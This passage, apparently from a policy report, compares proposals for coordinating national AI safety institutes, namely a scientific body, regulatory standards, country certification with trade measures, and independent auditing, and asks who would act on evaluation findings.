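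Fort proposed different groups of countries for different standards. Like-minded governments could agree on safety thresholds, while the United States and China might be able to agree on common plans for responding to incidents. A global body could work on matters that benefit from the widest participation. This approach fits the evidence on security competition better than having the same members for every task.

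*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a much stronger arrangement, in which an international organisation would certify countries rather than companies by checking whether each country's oversight of AI met agreed standards. Participating governments would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Civil aviation is partly similar, since American regulators can restrict flights by airlines from countries whose safety oversight falls short.

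This plan would deal with the temptation to undercut other countries' rules, which networks of financial regulators struggled to resist. It would also work fairly well as models change, because a certificate would cover a system of oversight. But most of the Network's members have no such system. The plan also requires large economies to be willing to exclude one another's products, and it is hard to imagine the other nine members blocking American AI at present.

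The last proposal relies on independent auditors. Miles Brundage and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that these auditors should check developers' safety claims with deep access to confidential information. The paper defines four levels of assurance, the highest of which could support agreements between states. AI institutes could set the methods and check the auditors' competence, much as chemical authorities inspect private laboratories. This would spread the work beyond a few small public bodies.

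The company under audit usually pays the auditor. It may also control what the auditor can publish, as OpenAI could when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. If an institute inspected auditors' work, it would reduce the risk of carelessness or dishonesty, but a developer could still refuse a thorough audit unless a law, an insurer or a large customer required one.

| Proposal | Legal powers | Changing models | Measurement | Willingness to share |
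|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific body | None needed | Methods need frequent updates | Can start with weak methods and improve them | Most material can be public |
| Standards for regulators | Needed by whoever adopts them | Formal revision is slow | Needs settled methods | Little secret material |
| Certification with trade measures | Needed in every certified country | Certifies oversight, not models | Needs a test of good oversight | Governments must open their regulators to inspection |
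| Independent auditors | Law or contract must secure access | Continuing access would help | Auditors need the same methods as institutes | Auditors see secrets, and governments may get only summaries |

Of the four plans, a scientific body is the closest to what members can do now, and its work would also be useful under the other three. The chemicals system shows how members could go further if their governments passed the necessary laws. *Safer together* adds that institutes could specialise, one in incidents and another in evaluations. But it warns that an institute that relied on a partner for critical work would suffer if political tensions ended their cooperation.

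### Who would act on the findings?

A purely scientific network could produce excellent findings that nobody has to act on. For example, ten institutes might agree that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack and publish their uncertainties, but its developer could still release it.

Defenders of a scientific network reply that institutes get better access when they pose no threat to developers. American companies' behaviour partly supports this. In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others asked Congress to give the US institute a basis in law, and an earlier letter had praised it as a place to develop voluntary standards, as CSIS reported. Developers have also given institutes models with safeguards removed, which they might hesitate to do if every alarming result could lead to a ban.

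Companies may like an institute without regulatory powers because it can't delay their products. But UK AISI has no such powers and still didn't get access to Mythos 5.1. Even a network without these powers would face the trade-off between sharing results and keeping access that Adan and colleagues described.

Measurement laboratories avoid much of this conflict because other bodies do the enforcing. NIST maintains the American standards of mass and volume, but state and local inspectors check shop scales and petrol pumps against standards traceable to NIST's, and can order faulty devices out of use. Shopkeepers therefore have no reason to fear NIST, and inspectors don't have to develop their own standards. Under a similar division, AI institutes would develop and compare tests, and a separate regulator would decide what to do about the results. The House of Commons committee proposed roughly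 this for Britain, whereas the EU's AI Office does both jobs.
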